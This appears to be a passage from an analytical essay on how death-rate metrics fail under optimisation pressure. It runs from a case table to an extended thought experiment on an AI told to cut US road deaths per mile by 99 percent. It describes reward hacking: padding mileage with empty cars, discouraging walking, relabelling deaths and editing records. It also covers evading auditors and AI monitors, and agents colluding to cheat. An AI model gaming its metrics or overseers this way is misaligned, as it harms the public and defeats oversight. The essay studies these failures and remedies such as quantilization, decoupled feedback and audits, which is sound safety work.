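| Casualties at British speed cameras | Damaging, then contained | Untested: counts stayed in the familiar range | Contained: few signs that crashes moved elsewhere | Untested: funding came from fines, not from fewer casualties |
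| US crash-test ratings | Untested: no published audits of makers' own tests | Not triggered for drivers | Damaging for front passengers until IIHS tested their side | Damaging for a year (one Ford pickup), then contained |
| Early heartbeats | Not triggered: the drugs really suppressed them | Untested: the causal failure came first | Damaging, then contained | Not triggered: the failure needed no adversary |
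| Time to heart attack treatment | Not triggered: almost 100,000 admissions | Untested: the median fell only from 83 to 67 minutes | Not triggered, with moderate confidence | Mildly damaging: exclusion of slow cases |
| Deaths from all causes in a randomised trial | Contained: researchers report chance error | Untested: a trial compares only a few treatments | Not triggered: only survival lowers the count | Not triggered: chance assigns the patients |
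| Infant mortality, England and Wales | Not triggered: chance is about 2 percent | Contained: ONS separates the earliest births | Not triggered: relabelling cannot explain the long fall | Not triggered: recording changes made the rate look worse |
| Infant mortality, Cuba | Not triggered: the anomaly is too large for chance | Damaging in rankings of low-rate countries | Damaging: staff probably recorded infant deaths as stillbirths | Damaging, with moderate confidence |
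| New York surgeons' death rates | Contained in the official tables | Untested: the rate only about halved | Probably damaging: generous recording of risk factors | Damaging in the early 1990s: refusal of very sick patients |
| English hospital mortality ratios | Not triggered: thousands of patients per hospital | Untested: the ratio fell by a quarter | Damaging for a few hospitals, contained for most | Damaging where hospitals coded for the rating |
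| Chinese accidental deaths | Untested: officials adjusted the close cases | Untested: the true fall is unknown | Damaging: officials moved deaths to other causes | Damaging: officials supplied their own count |
| Reward models | Contained: it shrinks gains without reversing them | Contained with outside tests, damaging without | Damaging: padded answers | Untested: the models were too weak to cheat |
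| AI agents on scored tasks | Not triggered: noise was not the main cause | Damaging on impossible tasks | Contained in 2025, damaging in July 2026 | Contained in 2025, damaging in July 2026 |

### What protected the measures

Chance clearly misled people in only one of the human cases, the speed cameras, and statisticians eventually corrected for it. Statistical methods deserve only part of the credit for how rarely this happened, because in six of the eleven cases either the counts or the effect was large enough to leave little noise to correct. The methods mattered most where people had divided the deaths into small groups, by stretch of road, surgeon or treatment.

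Whether a metric was part of the goal does not reliably predict whether it escaped causal failure. Deaths from all causes in a randomised trial were part of the goal and held up, and early heartbeats were not part of it and misled doctors badly. But Cuba's infant deaths and China's accidental deaths were also counts of real deaths, and both counts failed. The time to heart attack treatment is not part of the goal, yet it seems to have held up, probably because doctors understood how reopening an artery helps.

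People care whether somebody died, but a death metric also depends on whether the death counts as "infant", "road" or "within seven days". Being close to the goal protects the count against treatments that don't work, but people can still lower it by moving deaths across those boundaries.

Extremal failure was untested in seven of the eleven cases, mainly because the measures had not moved far. British road deaths have fallen 81 percent from their peak, and deaths and serious injuries may only now be starting to diverge. Extremal failure did appear in infant mortality in England and Wales, which fell 97 percent, further than anything else in the table, as births before 24 weeks came to dominate the rate. A floor at zero limits how far the number can fall, but it is weaker protection than it sounds because the few deaths that remain may be of a different kind from those people set out to prevent.

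Agents exploited six of the eleven measures, though they exploited treatment times only mildly. A second count helped only if somebody used it and it covered the part of the measure that the agents controlled. The Chinese Ministry of Health's separate estimate of road deaths did not restrain anyone because nobody used it. New York checked deaths among surgeons' patients against official death records, but this did not cover the patients whom surgeons had refused.

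The proportions in the table mean little. Infant mortality and road deaths are well-known measures partly because they lasted, and organisations tend to drop measures that fail early. Scandals like the Chinese death ceilings are also easier to find than ordinary failures. The cases can show how a failure happened or what prevented it, but not how often measures stay reliable under pressure.

### A 99 percent cut in road deaths per mile

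Suppose the US government tells a capable AI to cut road deaths per mile by 99 percent, and lets it carry out most of its own plans. The goal is for people to travel without being killed or badly hurt. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. The target is 0.011, or about 366 deaths a year at present mileage. Infant mortality in England and Wales fell by a smaller proportion over about 140 years.

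Safer vehicles would serve the goal directly, and self-driving cars have already made much progress toward it. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, with 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study that found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

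If every vehicle in the country matched the 95 percent figure and deaths fell in proportion, about 1,830 people a year would still die, five times the target. The number might be smaller, because about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in some of those a human driver presumably ran into the robotaxi. It might also be larger, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

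It would also be hard to know in advance whether a new design met the target. A test fleet would have to drive about 27 billion miles without a death, roughly 100 times as far as Waymo's cars had gone, to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below 0.011. Until then, the AI and its supervisors would have to judge designs by simulated crashes, near misses and minor injuries, which are surrogates with the same weakness as early heartbeats.

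Another option is to keep people indoors, but the pandemic showed that a general lockdown would not work. The United States had 9,164 road deaths in the second quarter of 2020, almost the same as the 9,193 a year earlier. NHTSA's death rate rose from 1.09 to 1.43, which implies that mileage fell by about 24 percent. Either people had given up the safer journeys, or the remaining driving had become more dangerous.

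The AI would lower the death rate more by keeping particular people at home, starting with pedestrians. NHTSA counts pedestrian deaths but divides by vehicle miles only, so discouraging walking reduces the deaths without reducing the mileage. English parents did something similar when they stopped letting children out near traffic. This is a causal failure that works through an intermediary, people's exposure to traffic. It could also become an extremal failure, because nobody has observed a country where hardly anyone walks, and the resulting illness and isolation would not appear in the road statistics.

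It would be simpler for the AI to pad the mileage by sending empty cars around deserted roads day and night. Extra miles lower the rate only if they are safer than the average mile, so empty cars on deserted roads would be ideal. If safer vehicles had already brought the rate down to 0.055, adding four harmless empty-car miles for every real one, about 13 trillion extra miles a year, would bring it to 0.011.

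This would still be a cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, even though nobody would have falsified anything. Making up the mileage would instead be metric manipulation. That would be somewhat harder, because NHTSA gets its mileage figures from another agency, the Federal Highway Administration.

Relabelling deaths is metric manipulation too. NHTSA counts a death only if it happens within 30 days of a crash that involved a motor vehicle on a public road. An AI with influence over hospitals and police records could keep a patient alive until the thirty-first day, or have a street crash recorded as happening in a private car park. In 2025, hiding 400 deaths would have lowered the rate by about 1 percent. If real deaths fell to 766, hiding 400 would be enough to meet the target. Hiding the same number of deaths lowers the rate by a larger percentage when there are fewer deaths, which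 is also why low infant mortality made cheating more effective in Cuba.

Definitions can change a count a great deal even when everyone is honest. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS researchers looked at 736 crashes that happened while a vehicle was driving itself and considered only 22 percent of them likely to be police-reportable. Anyone who could choose between counting all crashes and counting only police-reportable ones could change the crash rate by a factor of more than four without changing the cars.

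### Luck and honest mistakes

An AI that searches more widely will also find more lucky results. Suppose it tries 1,000 useless road safety schemes, each in a district that averages 4 road deaths a year. About 18 of those districts will have no deaths that year by chance, and copying their schemes across the country would achieve nothing. Statisticians used a weighted average to correct for this kind of luck at the camera sites, and a capable AI should apply that kind of correction more consistently than people do.

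Demski and Garrabrant note that the full calculation for this remedy is often too large to carry out, and that its answer deserves trust only if the true process is among the possibilities it includes. An AI trained to predict which schemes will work has reason to discount those that did well by luck, but one rewarded for this year's recorded rate does not. Regressional error is probably less of a threat from a capable AI than it was from human institutions, as long as someone else checks the AI's estimates.

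A capable AI should also make fewer honest mistakes about causes, but it could not avoid all of them by reasoning alone. Even an AI that suspected early heartbeats were only a sign of heart damage would have needed a placebo-controlled trial to find out that the drugs used to suppress them were killing patients.

An AI with a perfect model of American traffic could still produce a causal failure, because it could predict exactly how empty cars affect the death rate. Better understanding prevents accidental causal failures but makes deliberate ones easier, so whether AI makes this failure worse depends mostly on the AI's aims.

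### Plans that nobody has tried

The case that extremal failure will get worse is stronger. For sixty years British governments chose from a fairly short list of measures, such as seat belts, drink-driving limits and better junctions, none of which changed daily life much. An AI could compare millions of combinations, including many that no ministry would think of or dare to propose. A target of 99 percent would push it towards the strange combinations, because no ordinary plan comes close to meeting it.

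Predicting the side effects would help less than it seems, because an AI that checks every plan against a model of what could go wrong may choose one whose faults the model misses. Demski and Garrabrant think human judgment would fail in the same way if someone had optimized the proposals to look good to the person judging them. A panel of road safety experts would therefore judge the plan the AI chose less reliably than a plan picked at random.

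They describe one remedy that limits the search itself. It is called *quantilization*, and it starts from a set of options that people trust on average, such as every plan that road engineers have proposed in the last fifty years. The AI ranks these plans and picks one at random from the top fraction f. If the plans misjudge their own benefits by c on average, then

expected overstatement of the chosen plan ≤ c / f

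because in the worst case all the error is in the top fraction. Suppose c is 1 percentage point. If the AI picks from the top tenth, the chosen plan overstates its benefit by at most 10 points on average. If it picks from the top hundredth, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

Engineers have probably never proposed a realistic plan to cut deaths per mile by 99 percent, so an AI restricted to their plans would miss the target. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted set of options would come from. They worry that people would be tempted to keep lowering f, because each reduction would seem to improve the results until something went wrong, perhaps suddenly. An AI that works this way also has no particular reason to build the same limit into its successors.

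### Faster agents with fewer people in the way

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case that adversarial pressure will grow. They argue that where society already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than people do. They also expect AI labour to be too fast, large-scale and complex for people to oversee.

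An AI could change its tactics faster than full road-death data come out. NHTSA's first full file of 2025 deaths is due in early 2027, and the agency relies on estimates until then. An AI that started work in January 2025 and changed its tactics every week would have had about a hundred attempts before that file came out.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that institutions stay responsive to human needs partly because people staff them. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials use judgment when they apply the rules. Anyone who wants to relabel a road death needs a doctor, a coroner or a police officer to go along with it. If AI systems did those jobs, there might be nobody to refuse.

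The human cases support this only weakly. Doctors in Cuba and local officials in China could have refused to misreport deaths, but many apparently did not. New York's surgeons used their discretion to turn patients away. The British count of road deaths was protected mainly because the people who kept the records gained nothing by changing them. Automation need not remove that protection, as long as the AI systems that keep the records do not answer to whoever is being judged.

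A capable AI can also build a detailed picture of its evaluators. Chinese officials needed to know only their ceiling and how close they were to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days preparing for a check that did not exist. A road safety AI would benefit from knowing which records NHTSA compares, how large a discrepancy it tolerates and which figures politicians quote. The AI might guess wrong, as those agents did, but even a wrong guess can lead to harmful behaviour.

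An adversary can arise without anyone deliberately building one. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a rich enough set of options is bound to include some that work against whoever is searching it, and that these may not turn up until the search is powerful. A related problem they raise is how to delegate a task to a subordinate system without in effect asking it to convince its superior that the task is done. If the road safety AI set up a second system to reduce the deaths in hospital records, the second system could succeed by editing the records.

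*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair point about forecasts of where society will end up, but the claim about adversarial pressure requires a much weaker assumption about progress, because current agents already cheat on scored tasks and cooperate with each other to do it.

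### Cheaper audits and a floor at zero

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), by Katja Grace, is the best-known collection of replies. Grace disputes the argument that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, but several of her points apply to measurement.

Defences tend to improve as attacks do. If AI writes much more persuasive advertisements, for example, people may soon become much better at resisting them. For road deaths, AI would also make auditing cheaper. An AI auditor could repeat every week the kind of cross-check that researchers made of Brazil's road deaths.

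The auditor could catch large-scale relabelling by checking a small number of records. Suppose the road safety AI had relabelled one in ten of all the deaths that followed a crash. An auditor who examined 30 of all the deaths that followed a crash, chosen at random, would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

This reply works well against relabelled deaths and invented mileage, because deaths and journeys leave traces that the AI does not control. It doesn't help with empty cars or discouraged pedestrians, where every record is accurate and somebody has to notice that the plan is bad. AI monitors are less reliable at noticing this, and in ImpossibleBench they missed much of the cheating on realistic tasks.

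The auditor also has to be separate from the system it audits. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same principle in AI training. In standard reinforcement learning, the feedback about a situation comes from that situation, so an agent that corrupts its surroundings can also corrupt its feedback. China's death ceilings worked the same way. In *decoupled* reinforcement learning, the feedback comes from somewhere else, so the agent can learn the right values even if some of the feedback is corrupt.

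A death rate cannot fall below zero, whereas a reward model's score may have no upper limit. The floor at zero limits how much an AI can gain by cheating on a death rate, and an AI with a fixed target has no reason to continue once it has met the target. Chinese officials, too, mostly stopped not far below their ceilings.

However, while deaths cannot fall below zero, mileage has no upper limit, and nothing in the rate limits the harms it leaves out, such as journeys that people no longer make. The reply is therefore right about the metric but doesn't show that the harm is limited. A modest target would probably give more protection than the limit of zero deaths does. If the government had asked for a 30 percent cut, safer vehicles alone could achieve it, and the AI would have little reason to look for stranger methods.

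### Training an AI's aims

Developers can influence an AI's aims through training, whereas a ministry has to work with whatever ambitions its officials already have. Grace thinks an AI trained on human values might end up with very similar ones. She compares this with image generators, which learn from examples what a face looks like and almost never leave out the nose. Kulveit and colleagues, though much more pessimistic overall, accept that successfully controlled AI systems would not take bribes or build up their own power, which officials sometimes do.

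The wide range of cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests suggests that training makes a difference. But the comparison with faces seems too generous, because anyone can see that a nose is missing, while an AI with slightly wrong values might behave well in every test people think of. Grace herself makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers wanted, because its real values could be almost anything. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer her point by point and argue that current alignment techniques are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

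An ordinary reward-seeking agent does well by taking control of its reward. Demski and Garrabrant describe an alternative from Daniel Dewey that has no real equivalent among human officials. The agent judges every plan by its present estimate of what people value, so it would rate editing the death records badly because that saves nobody. If this design worked, it would remove the motive for tampering.

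The estimate would still have to be right. If it were deaths per mile, the empty cars would score extremely well, because they really would lower that rate. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such an agent might also change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, for instance by persuading everyone to prefer staying at home.

Of the replies, this one gives the best reason to hope that AI could do better than human institutions did. But it depends on developers succeeding, and so far they have succeeded much more with some models than with others.

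### Companies were already good at this

Grace's most general objection is that the argument for an AI catastrophe would also apply to companies. Companies pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. They cause real problems, but people have mostly kept them under control.

The human cases partly support her. Carmakers, hospitals and provincial governments were capable organisations with strong reasons to exploit a measure, and many did, but the measures usually kept some of their value. Crash-test ratings still predicted which drivers would survive. Even in Cuba, infant mortality corrected for misreporting fell by about three-quarters.

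One objection is that companies are made of people, who restrain them, whereas an AI might be cleverer or more single-minded. Grace replies that the argument about AI must then rest explicitly on those differences. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues make such an argument. They argue that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because they depended on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that AI could end that dependence. Grace concedes part of the objection, since she expects incentives to keep a narrower range of aims in line when the agent is more capable.

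For road deaths, the most important difference may be how much money and effort it takes to game the measure. A ministry that wanted to inflate the mileage would once have had to hire people to drive trillions of miles, and hiding most of the deaths would have required thousands of people to keep quiet. AI makes the labour cheaper and such schemes easier to find. A measure's past success is therefore poor evidence that it will hold up against AI if gaming it was too expensive or laborious, and better evidence if the agents couldn't alter the records.

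Grace also argues that much of a person's power comes from what society allows them to do, and that people can decide how much to allow an AI. A road safety AI that can recommend plans, but cannot alter death records, mileage data or its own grader, has fewer ways to cheat than a Chinese provincial leader had. The restriction has to be a real barrier, unlike OpenAI's separation of its agents in July 2026.
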